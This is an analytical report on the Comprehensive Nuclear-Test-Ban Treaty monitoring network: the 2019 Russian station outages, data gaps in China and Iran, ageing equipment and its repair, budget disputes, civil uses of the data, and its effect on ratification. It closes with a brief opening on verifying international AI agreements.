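On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. In the nearby city of Severodvinsk, radiation briefly rose to about 16 times the average, according to News Tribune. Analysts at the Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

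Russia had seven working radionuclide stations at the time. The two nearest to the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on 10 August. The Fiji Times reported that Lassina Zerbo, then head of the Secretariat, had published a simulation in which the plume reached Dubna on 10 August and Kirov on 11 August. By 13 August only two of the seven stations were still sending data, according to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019). The other three that had stopped were Zalesovo, Peleduy and Bilibino, all much further east.

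Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August Zerbo announced that Peleduy and Bilibino had resumed transmission and were sending the missing data. He praised the operators' "excellent cooperation" (TASS). The instruments at those two stations had therefore kept recording, and the communication link could have either failed or been cut deliberately.

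The same day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending data was "strictly voluntary" and that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. The treaty did not yet require Russia to send data, but Russia's facility agreement was already in force and, if it followed the standard terms, did require it. Ryabkov's second point was stronger, because the accident was not a nuclear test and the radioactive traces could have helped foreign experts work out how the engine was built.

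Russia had both the means and a motive to cut off the data. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) points out that the Defence Ministry both operated the stations and conducted the missile test. The two stations that kept sending data, at Ussuriysk and in Kamchatka, were away from the plume. Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna who works closely with the CTBTO, told DW that the pattern could indicate a deliberate shutdown. The loss of data from Bilibino is harder to explain, because the station lay outside the simulated plume and Russia had little to gain from cutting off its data.

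Russia's weather service later named four isotopes it had found in Severodvinsk. According to Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, the list confirmed that the accident involved nuclear fission but revealed little else. Stations in Mongolia and northern China were the best placed to fill the gap. But in Schöppner's model the plume travelled almost entirely over Russia, so stations abroad could not fully replace the missing ones.

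### China's slow connection

China began sending regular data from its stations only in January 2014. The data centre therefore located North Korea's first three tests without China's seismic stations, including the one at Hailar in the north-east. The Secretariat certified no Chinese station until December 2016.

Uncertified stations can send data, as China's did from 2014, but their equipment ages while they wait for certification. By 2025, less than ten years after China's first certificate, work was under way to replace equipment at Hailar and Lanzhou, the country's two primary seismic stations.

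Progress has tended to follow high-level visits. Data began to flow less than five months after Zerbo's trip in August 2013, and Floyd handed over the Kunming certificate in Beijing in October 2025. This timing suggests that decisions in Beijing mattered more than technical faults, although the visits may just have been convenient occasions to announce finished work.

Faster certification would probably not have settled the American allegation of a test at Lop Nur in June 2020. China already had two certified primary seismic stations by then, yet NORSAR found the two small events only in data from Kazakhstan. Building every station on the treaty's list would not help, because the list includes none in Xinjiang, the region around the test site.

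### Iran's objections

Iran's first station began working in December 2001. According to The Irish Times' *Iran denies breach of ban on nuclear testing*, a CTBTO spokeswoman said that it had stopped sending data at the end of January 2002. Iran's ambassador in Vienna called this "erroneous" and insisted that his country had always supplied data.

In December 2009 Iran objected to a new seismic station across the border in Turkmenistan. Abolfazl Zohrehvand, an adviser to Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, called the CTBT an "espionage treaty" that contradicted national sovereignty. RFE/RL reports that he also suggested Iran had halted plans to build stations on its own territory. The CTBTO replied that negotiators had chosen the Turkmen site in the mid-1990s, in talks that included Iran.

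Iran gave another explanation during Donald Trump's first term, after reports that Washington had allowed an American company to export satellite equipment for Iran's stations. American law restricts such exports, so connecting the stations required a waiver. Iran's foreign ministry denied that any stations were active. Its spokesman said Iran sent no data because it had signed the treaty but not ratified it, according to Financial Tribune's *Iran's nuclear activities not being monitored by CTBTO*.

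In March 2019 the CTBTO listed one certified station in Iran and two that were installed but not certified (CTBTO 2019). The certified station, PS21, is 45 kilometres north-west of Tehran (CTBTO's *Six more IMS stations certified*). Certification does not guarantee that Iran still sends data, so the total of 293 certified stations may overstate how much of the network is sending data.

Iran's argument about ratification is weak, because China, Israel and the United States have not ratified the treaty either, yet all three host certified stations. The fear of spying is easier to understand. A seismometer near Tehran would record bombs as well as nuclear tests, and every signatory can receive the network's data, including Israel and the United States, which attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026.

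Iran's more recent concern is that the Secretariat might exceed its provisional mandate. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna said in *Iran Statment before 66th CTBTO PrepCom* (2026) that this could give some nuclear-weapon states less reason to ratify. But withholding data also hurts Iran. When rumours of a test spread in 2024, records from stations inside the country would have been some of the best evidence that it had not conducted one.

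### Telling a fault from a decision

Most stations that are not sending data have broken down or lost their connection. At 2024 rates of data availability, the data missing from certified stations at any moment is about as much as 29 of them would supply. Urgent purchases in 2025 were for stations in Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand, as well as China and Russia, that had failed or might soon fail.

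Particle stations were unavailable about 4.5% of the time in 2024. Even if a government hiding something would always cut off the relevant station, missing data from one chosen station would be at most 22 times as likely if the government was hiding something as if it was not. If the chance of concealment was 1 in 10,000 beforehand, the missing data would raise it only to about 1 in 450.

Several stations failing together is much stronger evidence. If Russia's seven stations failed independently at the 2024 rate, at least five would be down together on about one day in 290,000, or roughly one every 800 years. Pollack reports a separate calculation by the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who also found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently stop sending data within days of each other.

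The weak point is the assumption that stations fail independently. According to CTBTO, eight signatories manage their own part of the communications network, and in such a country one fault could cut off several stations. If such faults happened on one day in 1,000, five silent stations could raise the odds of concealment by a factor of at most about 1,000, however unlikely five separate failures would be. Starting from 1 in 10,000, the probability of concealment would rise to at most about 9%.

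In August 2019 a deliberate shutdown was much more likely to begin with. The accident was public knowledge, Russian officials had contradicted each other about the radiation, and the nearest stations stopped sending data around the time the plume was due to arrive. A single fault would also not easily explain why stations stopped on different days while two others kept working. A deliberate shutdown is the most likely explanation, though nobody outside Russia has proved it.

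The same reasoning is almost useless for China or Iran. If a station has already been silent for years, its silence on the day of a suspicious event adds no information. An outage is informative only at a station that normally works. If Russia's stations had been down 10% of the time, five independent failures would have coincided about one day in 5,700, or once in 16 years. As stations become less reliable, a government can more easily pass off a deliberate shutdown as a fault.

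## Keeping ageing stations working

The treaty requires the monitoring network to be ready on the day the treaty enters into force. If that day had come soon after 2000, most of the equipment would have been new, but the oldest stations have now been running for more than 25 years. The Secretariat has to replace their parts while it is still trying to finish the network. It calls this work recapitalization, which ranges from installing new instruments to rebuilding a station.

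Many stations were built around the same time, so their equipment tends to wear out and need replacing around the same time. The Secretariat certified 36 facilities in 2003 alone. In *The development of a long term strategy*, Perez Campos and Grobbelaar (2025) put 36% of stations at the recapitalization stage, 9% at the stage of major improvements, 51% in ordinary operation, and 4% still in installation and certification.

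Replacement of equipment has fallen behind. After a major equipment change, the Secretariat revalidates the station, which means checking it against the specifications again. Pérez Campos (2025), who heads the Secretariat's monitoring division, uses revalidations as a rough measure of how much has been replaced in *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System*. Her chart for 2000 to 2024 shows 273 certified stations but only 60 revalidated ones. She calls the backlog "technical debt", meaning that work put off still has to be done, often at a higher price.

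In 2025 the Secretariat worked on 62 recapitalization projects and completed 13 of them, 11 at stations and two on noble gas systems. At 11 stations a year, reaching all 293 certified stations would take almost 27 years. This estimate rests on only one year, and the 49 unfinished projects may raise the rate, but some projects replace only part of a station.

### Deciding what to replace

The Secretariat divides each type of station into subsystems and estimates how long each should last. It starts with the manufacturers' figures, where they exist, and adjusts them using its own failure records from the past 20 years and reports from station operators. It also considers whether a part can be repaired, whether it will soon be obsolete, and whether maintaining it would cost more than replacing it.

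According to CTBTO, priority goes to parts that fail often and to parts whose failure would put a station out of action for a long time, so age alone does not decide which parts come first. Suppose a digitizer, which converts a sensor's signal into numbers, has a 10% chance of failing in any year and takes two weeks to replace, while an undersea cable has a 1% chance of failing but takes four years to repair. On average, the station would lose 1.4 days of data a year to digitizer failures and 14.6 days to cable failures, so the cable is the greater risk.

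Spare parts can shorten the outages caused by common failures. They are easier to stock if many stations use the same equipment, which is one reason the Secretariat tries to standardize it. But Perez Campos and Grobbelaar report that spares for older equipment are running low, and they expect some specialized suppliers to disappear.

Parts that have proved robust stay in service beyond their planned life. This is sensible up to a point, because a planned lifespan is only an estimate, and replacing a working part uses money that could go towards replacing a weaker one. The practice has let the Secretariat postpone a good deal of spending, but CTBTO now considers it unsustainable for equipment that has outlived its usefulness. A sound instrument may depend on a computer that nobody can repair any more, or that can no longer protect its data against tampering. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar advise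 against running equipment until it fails, because a station could then send no data for a long time.

In 2025 the Secretariat made 18 urgent purchases for 14 stations that no longer met their requirements or might soon fail to meet them. Ten of the stations were radionuclide stations, which have pumps and detectors to maintain. Six of the 14 were also on that year's recapitalization list, so either their problems had prompted the replacement or the replacement had not arrived in time.

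More than 130 stations received maintenance or technical support during the year, on site or remotely. This figure includes routine jobs such as restocking spares, so it is not a count of breakdowns. Buildings and power supplies, as well as instruments, need maintenance. In a survey of station operators and national experts, about 60% of stations appeared to need some work on their infrastructure (Perez Campos, Grobbelaar and Rocco, *Collaborating with Station Operators for Developing the International Monitoring System Sustainment Strategy*).

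### How much data arrives

The best measure of this upkeep is data availability, the share of expected data that a station delivers in usable form. The table compares CTBTO's 2024 averages for certified stations with the yearly targets in the Commission's specifications.

| Type of station | Average in 2024 | Target | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrasound | 97.5% | 98% | −0.5 |
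| Radionuclide particles | 95.5% | 95% | +0.5 |
| Primary seismic | 87.8% | 98% | −10.2 |
| Noble gas | 87.3% | 95% (a goal) | −7.7 |
| Hydroacoustic | 84.5% | 98% | −13.5 |

Auxiliary seismic stations had the lowest average, at 84.1%.

The data missing from the primary seismic network equals what five or six of its 45 certified stations would supply in a year. The average could be the same whether a few stations were silent throughout or all of them had short gaps, but the difference matters a great deal because neighbouring stations can cover a short gap more easily than a permanent one. In the hydroacoustic network, one broken cable had cut off half of one of the 11 stations. That accounts for about 4.5 percentage points of the shortfall, or about 9 if the Secretariat counted the whole station as unavailable.

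The G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, told Working Group B in March that in the second half of 2025 availability had risen for hydroacoustic stations and fallen for infrasound stations. In August the G-77 and China (2026) reported that both trends had continued in the first half of 2026, though availability remained high overall. The fall in infrasound availability could be an early sign of ageing. It could also be a side effect of replacement, since a station cannot send data while engineers are rebuilding it, and 14 of the 62 projects in 2025 were at infrasound stations.

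### Three broken hydrophone stations

Stations with underwater hydrophones are the most expensive in the network, according to *Lifecycle of IMS hydroacoustic hydrophone stations, and technical approach to their sustainment*. There are only six of them, and three have been out of action for years.

Station HA3 is on Robinson Crusoe Island in the Juan Fernández archipelago, about 670 kilometres west of the Chilean mainland. In its 2003 trial it delivered 99.9% of its data (CTBTO's *HA03, Juan Fernandez Islands, Chile*). In February 2010 it stopped transmitting 50 minutes after a large earthquake off Chile, when the resulting tsunami reached the island and devastated the main settlement.

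Rebuilding HA3 took four years and cost more than $20 million, according to CTBTO's *Welcome back HA03*. For comparison, the Capital Investment Fund spent $23.5 million on the whole network in 2025. The first new data reached Vienna on 2 March 2014. Until then, coverage of large parts of the South Pacific suffered, because the hydroacoustic network, with 11 stations, has little redundancy.

HA4, in the Crozet Islands, was still out of action at that point, and engineers did not finish replacing it until the end of 2016. Like HA3, it needed new underwater equipment as well as new cables.

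The third station, HA8, is at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. It has two groups of three hydrophones, one north of the island and one south. In March 2014, the same month that HA3 returned to service, the cable to the northern group broke 189 kilometres from shore. The southern group kept working, but the northern one sent no data for 12 years.

A US Navy ship surveyed the seabed in February 2017 to find out whether the cable could be repaired or had to be replaced (Turfitt, 2017, *Naval Oceanography Assists International Monitoring System*). In 2024 the Secretariat was still studying the cable route. In 2025 it tested the shore end, ordered new cable and inspected a suitable ship.

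The ship, the *CS Teneo*, loaded in Singapore and reached the site in 2026. CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* describes the work:

1. The crew lowered a grapnel almost two kilometres to the seabed. It caught the cable on the far side of the break, cut it and held the end that led to the hydrophones.
2. With that end on board, the team connected it to test equipment. The hydrophones had been without power since 2014, and nobody knew whether they would respond. They did, and their data were good.
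3. The crew put this end back on the seabed and recovered the cable on the shore side of the break.
4. Technicians spliced in a length of better-armoured cable, first to the shore side. The ship laid it back towards the hydrophones, where they made the second joint.

Data reached Vienna again on 17 June 2026. The United States and Britain supported the repair, with smaller contributions from Denmark, Finland, Israel and Slovakia. All 11 hydroacoustic stations now work fully, which no other part of the network has achieved.

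CTBTO regards the repair as a reason to mend old stations instead of rebuilding them. The hydrophones were still good after 26 years in the sea, six years longer than such equipment is expected to last. But the team was also lucky that the break was in the cable, well away from the hydrophones, and that both grapnels caught the cable at the first attempt, which is unusual. The expedition took little more than a month, so most of the 12 years must have gone on surveys, planning and probably finding the money.

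If a hydrophone had failed instead, the job would have been much harder. Cables link the three hydrophones in a group, and the present design makes it difficult to remove one without disturbing the others. Engineers are therefore developing a modular version with connectors that can be joined or separated underwater. They have successfully tested a prototype latch that would let a repair crew detach a single hydrophone.

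The modular system is not yet in use. After more tests, the Secretariat may introduce parts of it when it next has to repair a station, and will consider a fully modular design for the next generation. Depth will remain a problem. Most of the network's cables lie no deeper than 2,500 metres, but the one at Wake Island in the Pacific reaches about 5,200 metres, according to CTBTO's *Technical description of the IMS Hydroacoustic Network* (2026).

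### Auxiliary stations and their hosts

Only four of the 62 recapitalization projects in 2025 were at auxiliary seismic stations, which make up 110 of the 293 certified stations. That is about one project for every 27 auxiliary stations, compared with one for every three stations of other types.

The difference arises largely because each host pays for the upkeep of its auxiliary stations. This arrangement made sense in the 1990s, when most of these stations belonged to observatories that would have maintained them anyway. It still works reasonably well for a station in a larger network that has its own technicians and spares. The United States, for example, pays for the upkeep of every station on its territory, including those that the common budget would otherwise cover.

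A single auxiliary seismic station is hard to maintain in a poor country. *International collaboration for sustaining CTBTO International Monitoring System auxiliary seismic stations* (Sundod, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes hosts with little money, old equipment and harsh local conditions. In 2025, the EU, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan helped pay for the upkeep of such stations. Two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan resumed operation that year, and the Secretariat stabilized others in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka. It also bought new equipment for stations in Bangladesh, Djibouti, Morocco, Peru and the Philippines.

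Donations can get a station working again, but they are a poor way to maintain one, because a seismometer needs attention every year and a grant usually arrives after something has gone wrong and lasts only as long as the donor's interest. Paying for auxiliary stations from the common budget would be more reliable, and every signatory benefits from the more precise event locations they provide. However, this would depart from the treaty's division of costs, and governments that already maintain their own stations would in effect also pay for other countries' stations. In 2025 the Secretariat gave states a first estimate of what the auxiliary stations need, with options for addressing those needs.

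### A twenty-year plan

In 2023 the Secretariat proposed a larger plan for dealing with ageing, which includes the auxiliary stations. The first stage would address the most immediate needs in 2024 and 2025. The second would be a strategy for the following 20 years, which the Secretariat would review every six years. *Building the International Monitoring System Sustainment Strategy*, by Perez Campos, Grobbelaar and Rocco, reports that a committee of outside experts advised on the strategy.

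To estimate the cost, the Secretariat combined the age of each station's equipment with the expected life and average price of its replacement. This shows roughly how much work falls due each year. The need is uneven because many stations are of similar age, which makes it awkward to fund from a budget that hardly changes from year to year. Pérez Campos compared the yearly needs with the average over the 20 years. Governments could plan more easily if they paid the average each year, but the Secretariat would need to be able to save money in quiet years for busy ones.

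In *Opening Statement of the Executive Secretary*, Floyd (2024) told the Commission in November 2024 that keeping funding at its current level "won't work". As alternatives, the Secretariat was preparing an "optimal" scenario and a set of variations on it to show how the cost changed under different assumptions. Floyd wanted a permanently higher budget and asked states to decide in 2025, in time for the 2026–27 budget.

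In its first draft of the 2026 budget, in May 2025, the Secretariat proposed $163.3 million, an increase of 17%, according to the G-77 and China (2025). Nearly all of the increase was for verification, which would have risen from roughly $111 million in 2025 to about $135 million. Verification also includes the data centre and preparations for inspections, so not all of that money would have gone to old stations.

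In November 2025, states froze the budget at $139.3 million, $24 million less than the Secretariat had proposed. Working Group A had agreed that any savings would go towards the stations and training, according to *Philippines Calls on States to Uphold Moratorium on Nuclear Weapons Testing* (2025). Such savings could help, but they are hard to rely on for 20 years of replacements.

The EU has been among the clearest supporters of more funding. In May 2026 it warned of growing technical debt and called for an "adequately funded" strategy. Norway, which hosts several stations, opposes across-the-board cuts but accepted in August that "difficult choices may become unavoidable" (Norway (2026)).

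The G-77 and China have been more cautious, saying that developing countries cannot afford large increases. They ask for zero real growth where feasible, meaning a budget that rises only with prices. At the 2.5% price increase assumed in the May 2025 draft, that would have meant about $142.8 million for 2026, far less than the Secretariat wanted but more than under the freeze. The group had also supported spending one-off surpluses on the stations, but insisted that this should set no precedent and not raise the regular budget (G-77 and China (2023)).

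In August 2025 the G-77 and China (2025) asked for enough staff and financial flexibility to carry out the strategy, so the group was not opposed to maintenance. Their main condition was that the strategy include training for developing countries, since new equipment is of little use without people who can run it. After the freeze, their statements referred to "any future" strategy instead of "the" strategy, which suggests that they no longer took its adoption for granted.

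The group also stresses that the network is still "provisional and testing in nature". A commentary from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, complains more bluntly that Americans have been paying for a supposedly interim organization for almost three decades. It is fair to ask why governments should commit to another 20 years of spending on a treaty that may never take effect, but the long repair at Diego Garcia shows that they could not let the stations decay and then restore them in the 180 days between the last ratification and entry into force.

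By August 2026 the Secretariat was also short of cash because some states had not paid their dues, and the long-term strategy was still under discussion. Under a frozen budget, any extra money for old stations would have to come from other activities or overheads, and states would have to decide what to cut. The EU wants the monitoring network to keep its priority. The G-77 and China want a balance between the network, the data centre and on-site inspections, and want to protect the training budget.

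## What states gain, and whether the network has brought ratification closer

Governments could pay for the network for another twenty years without the treaty taking effect. In the meantime, they get data, training and some civil benefits. Supporters of the treaty hope that a working system will persuade the remaining states to ratify. Others suspect that governments have less reason to ratify when they already enjoy most of the benefits.

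### Data, training and equipment

A state gets access to the network's data and analysis when it signs the treaty, and ratifying gives it no further access. To use the data, it needs a National Data Centre with computers, a secure connection to Vienna and somebody who can read the records. Many poorer signatories lacked some or all of these. In 2022 the Secretariat launched a programme called National Data Centres for All. By the end of 2025 it had helped 17 states to open or revive a centre and supplied 19 with equipment, according to the CTBTO. About 560 station operators, technical staff and other experts attended its courses and meetings in 2025. Somalia and Yemen received help that year, although neither has ratified.

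The poorest signatories pay very little for this. The UN scale's minimum share of 0.001% comes to roughly $815 plus €578 for 2025, far less than a set of computers is worth. But the Commission's income depends on a few rich states that have their own experts, need no training, and pay mainly for the monitoring itself. In 2005 the network already gave the United States coverage that its own intelligence system could not, according to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning*.

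Civil uses give states an extra return on the same spending. Experts met in Budapest in 2006 to discuss these uses, and one topic was how to justify the member states' investment to the wider scientific community (CTBTO (2007)).

### Tsunami warnings

On 26 December 2004, 78 of the network's stations recorded the earthquake off Sumatra that caused the Indian Ocean tsunami. Signatories with data centres, including Indonesia and Thailand, received the data almost at once. India, one of the countries hit hardest, received none because it had not signed the treaty. The offices that received the data watched for nuclear tests, and the Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system they could pass the data to.

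Signatories had already discussed civil uses for years with little result. In 2002 they agreed to give seismic data to the International Seismological Centre in Britain, but only old data. When they considered sending live data to tsunami warning centres, several objections came up:

- The treaty obliges the Secretariat to make its data available to the parties. Some governments took this to exclude everybody else, while the United States and others replied that the text does not forbid wider sharing.
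- Some feared that disaster warning would distract the Commission from its main task.
- A warning centre needs data around the clock, so supplying it would bring a system that was officially still under test closer to full operation.
- Brazil and Argentina argued that continuous data would remove an incentive for the United States to ratify.

The cost was a minor obstacle. The Secretariat estimated it at at least $250,000 a year, or about 0.25 percent of the 2005 budget.

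The disaster overcame most of the resistance. China and Israel, which had been cautious about confidentiality, did not oppose the plan, and on 4 March 2005 a special session of the Commission approved a trial. Under the decision, published by CTBTO (2005), the work "must not divert or change the task" of building and testing the verification system. In November 2006 the Commission agreed to supply live seismic and hydroacoustic data regularly (CTBTO).

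The extra stations save time because a warning centre can't locate an earthquake until its waves have reached several stations. If the third-nearest station is 4,000 kilometres away, waves travelling at 8 kilometres a second take more than eight minutes to reach it. If the centre can also use a station 2,000 kilometres away, it gets its third reading about four minutes sooner.

The terms for sharing data are still restrictive. Under CTBTO's *Model Tsunami Warning Agreement* (2007), only warning organizations approved by UNESCO can receive the data, and the procedure includes asking host states for their consent. In 2025 Cuba and Peru became the 21st and 22nd states to sign a tsunami warning agreement.

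### Fukushima and research

The accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011 tested the radionuclide stations. The station at Takasaki, about 200 kilometres from the plant, detected the release first. Stations in eastern Russia and on the American west coast followed within days, and in about two weeks the traces had spread around the northern hemisphere. Governments could follow the plume without relying on the Japanese authorities or the plant's owner, and could show worried citizens how low the levels were far from Japan. The Secretariat has since joined the committee that coordinates international agencies' responses to radiological emergencies. Its infrasound data might also help warn airlines of volcanic ash, according to CTBTO's *Views of the Provisional Technical Secretariat*.

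Researchers outside government can apply for free access to particular data, for example to study marine life or the climate. They need a contract with the Commission. At the end of 2025, 28 contracts were active, covering 60 users in 13 countries, which is very few for a global network with about thirty years of records. By comparison, more than 2,100 people attended the Commission's scientific conference that September.

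Opening the archive would cost little and probably produce a good deal of science. Stimson's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race*, a 2026 commentary from a Washington think tank, recommends open access. The main obstacle is still confidentiality, because some host states fear spying. It is unclear which governments would vote against it today, since the objections raised in 2005 concerned live data and many came from states that have not been publicly identified.

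### The Senate's vote in 1999

The United States was the first big test of whether verification would lead states to ratify the treaty. President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997, where it needed a two-thirds majority. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings until Clinton submitted two other agreements, one on missile defence and one on climate change.

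*Learning From the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kimball, 2009) describes how the Democrats then lost control of the process. They spent the summer of 1999 demanding hearings while opponents quietly gathered votes. Senator Jon Kyl later said that by 14 September, 34 senators had decided against the treaty, enough to block it. In late September the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered a vote at short notice, and the Democrats accepted. When they realized they would lose, 62 senators asked for a postponement, but a handful of opponents were ready to block the delay.

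On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty, with 51 votes against and 48 of the required 67 in favour. Only four Republicans supported it (USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999)). Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, complained that a 1980s treaty on medium-range missiles had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days of floor debate, while the test ban got "a couple of days" (Congressional Record (1999)).

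Verification was one of the main objections to ratification. Only about a third of the stations were sending data at the time (Meier 1999, *Verifying the CTBT*). A complete network would have answered some of the doubts, but not those of Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported several earlier arms control treaties. He thought the system would be inadequate "even if it is ever fully deployed". *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT* (Lugar 1999) also raised objections that more stations would not have answered: an inspection would need 30 of the Executive Council's 51 votes, the penalties for testing were weak, and the United States had not shown it could maintain its own warheads without tests. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, doubted that monitoring would ever identify the smallest explosions that the treaty forbids.

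A later Senate vote also suggests that verification did not decide every senator's position. *The U.S. Senate Vote on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Arms Control Association, 2004) notes that in 2003 the Senate approved a treaty with Russia on strategic warheads that had no special verification measures. The comparison is imperfect, because inspections under an older treaty were still running. But even with a finished network, ratification in 1999 would have needed 19 more votes, and Kyl had secured the 34 needed to block it before the Senate held its hearings.

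### Better monitoring and no second vote

After the defeat, General John Shalikashvili, Clinton's adviser on the treaty, asked for an independent review of the senators' technical concerns. The National Academy of Sciences published that review in 2002 as *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Holdren, Agnew and colleagues, a committee that included former directors of American weapons laboratories, judged that nobody could confidently hide an underground explosion larger than 1 or 2 kilotons, even with special efforts. But they assumed a complete and fully working network, and the Secretariat had then certified fewer than 50 of the 337 facilities.

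Most of the network had been built by the time a second committee reviewed it ten years later. Its report, the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), found that most of the seismic stations were running and could detect explosions well below 1 kiloton anywhere in the world, unless they were muffled. The radionuclide network had gone from almost nothing to nearly complete. American monitoring was better still, but much of it was secret, whereas Washington could discuss the international data openly with other governments.

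The improvement changed some minds. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, said in 2009 that Republicans might have been right to vote against the treaty ten years earlier but would be right to vote for it now. That April, Barack Obama promised to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but neither he nor any president since has secured a vote on the treaty. In 2018 the first Trump administration announced that it would not seek ratification but would continue to support the monitoring network.

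Better verification was not enough to secure American ratification. It may have made ratification more likely, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again, so nobody knows how many senators it would have persuaded.

### Who ratified, and when

The timing of other ratifications only weakly supports the idea that a working network attracts states to the treaty. The table uses figures from the National Academy of Sciences, Kimball and CTBTO.

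| Date | States that had ratified | Annex 2 states among them (of 44) | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | 93 | 31 | Fewer than 50 of 337 facilities certified |
| Autumn 2009 | 150 | 35 | About 280 of 321 stations built |
| End of 2025 | 178 | 35 | 301 of 321 stations installed |

Thirty-one of the 36 Annex 2 states that have ever ratified the treaty had done so by July 2002, when the network was mostly a plan. Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Vietnam, Colombia and Indonesia ratified later. This timing does not prove that the network had no effect, since the states that found ratification easiest would go first, and those left had stronger objections.

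Indonesia, the most interesting of the five, ratified in February 2012, when most of the network was working. It had an obvious interest in tsunami data, but it already had access to the data as a signatory. In 2009 its foreign minister had promised to ratify as soon as the United States did, and in 2010 his successor announced that Indonesia would go ahead without waiting. That seems more like an attempt to encourage other states to ratify than a response to better monitoring. The facility agreement for Indonesia's own stations took effect only in 2025.

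Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, when the network was nearly complete. President Putin presented this as matching the position of the United States, which had signed but not ratified the treaty. The network had not deteriorated, so American policy and the conflict over Ukraine are more likely explanations.

### The case that the network helps

Supporters can argue that a ban without monitoring would have been much easier to break. A government considering a secret test has to expect that stations in dozens of countries will record it and every signatory will see the data. Only North Korea has tested this century, and the network detected all six of its declared tests. Stimson's commentary describes the moratorium on testing as one of the few remaining limits on nuclear weapons, after the last treaty capping American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

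A working network also removes a cause of delay. If a future president finds enough votes for ratification, senators can review more than twenty years of results, whereas senators in 1999 had to rely on forecasts. The treaty would have a verification system from the day it entered into force.

At least one of the nine states, Israel, says that monitoring matters to its decision on ratification. At a conference on the treaty in September 2025, it named a robust verification system in the Middle East as one of its main considerations, and complained that some of its neighbours had not finished their stations or did not provide data. In *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs*, Bjertén (2025) records that Israel also tied its decision to the overall situation in the region. Egypt, which has two missing stations, argued at the same conference that the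 treaty could not be separated from universal membership of the NPT, which Israel has not joined. More money for stations would do little to resolve this dispute.

### The case that it lets states off

Critics can point to Brazil and Argentina's warning in 2005 that the United States would have "the best of both worlds" by receiving continuous data without ratifying the treaty. More than twenty years later, it still receives the data and has not ratified. The 2012 committee recommended that Washington support the network whether or not the treaty entered into force. This was sensible advice for American security, but it also meant that the United States could get most of what it wanted from the monitoring without another fight in the Senate.

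Russia's case is stronger evidence, because Russia kept its place in the Commission and its access to the data after withdrawing its ratification. In 2025 the Secretariat also held a training programme for Russian station operators at Dubna. The Commission had little choice, because a government that lost access might switch off its stations. That risk makes it hard to use the data as a reward for ratifying, especially with states whose stations the network depends on most.

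One good reply is that the hold-outs accept many of the treaty's burdens as well as its benefits. Kimball noted that the United States had already taken on most of the treaty's responsibilities by signing, paying its dues and stopping testing, but could not request an on-site inspection. Ratification would therefore bring it a real gain and add fairly little to its obligations, unless it wanted to test again.

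The second reply is that withholding data does not seem to work either. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never had the access that signatories get, and none has joined. India did not sign even after the 2004 tsunami, when its exclusion was most embarrassing. All three have other strong reasons for staying out, so they are a poor guide to how the United States or China would react to losing access. Still, if data were a powerful incentive, one might expect at least some movement toward joining.

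### What would settle it

The clearest test would be to give the data only to states that had ratified and see whether the others then ratified too. Nobody is likely to try this, because the United States, China and Russia could respond by withholding their own data or their dues. A second Senate vote on the treaty would be more informative than any evidence available now. If senators who had worried about verification cited the network's record and voted yes, that would support the view that the network has brought ratification closer. If they stopped objecting to verification but voted no for other reasons, that would suggest verification had never been the real obstacle. Government papers might also show whether officials in Washington or Beijing ever argued against ratification because they already had the data.

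The effect on testing is even harder to isolate, because the big powers stopped before the network existed. The Soviet Union halted its tests in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China stopped in 1996, and India and Pakistan after their tests of May 1998. The Secretariat certified the network's first station in 2000. Even Republican senators who had just voted against the treaty supported continuing the American moratorium, according to International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999). The network cannot have caused any of these decisions, though it may have helped them last. National satellites, fear of setting off a new round of tests, and the billions of dollars the United States has spent maintaining its warheads without explosions may also have helped.

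The most direct evidence that monitoring protects the moratorium comes from false alarms. In August 1997 the United States wrongly accused Russia of a nuclear test near Novaya Zemlya. Meier recounts that seismic stations outside the United States later helped to show that the event was an undersea earthquake. In 2024 the Secretariat's data helped to disprove rumours of a test in Iran. A government that believes a rival has tested may decide to test as well, so disproving such a claim can remove a reason to break the moratorium, whether or not more states ratify the treaty.

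## What could be built now to verify agreements on AI

An agreement on AI might limit the size of models anyone may train, or require safety tests before a model goes into wide use. To check compliance, states would need to know where large stocks of AI chips are, how much computation the chips do, and whether a given training run or deployment followed the rules. The equipment, procedures, staff and institutions for this would make up an AI verification infrastructure. Most of it exists only as designs and small prototypes.

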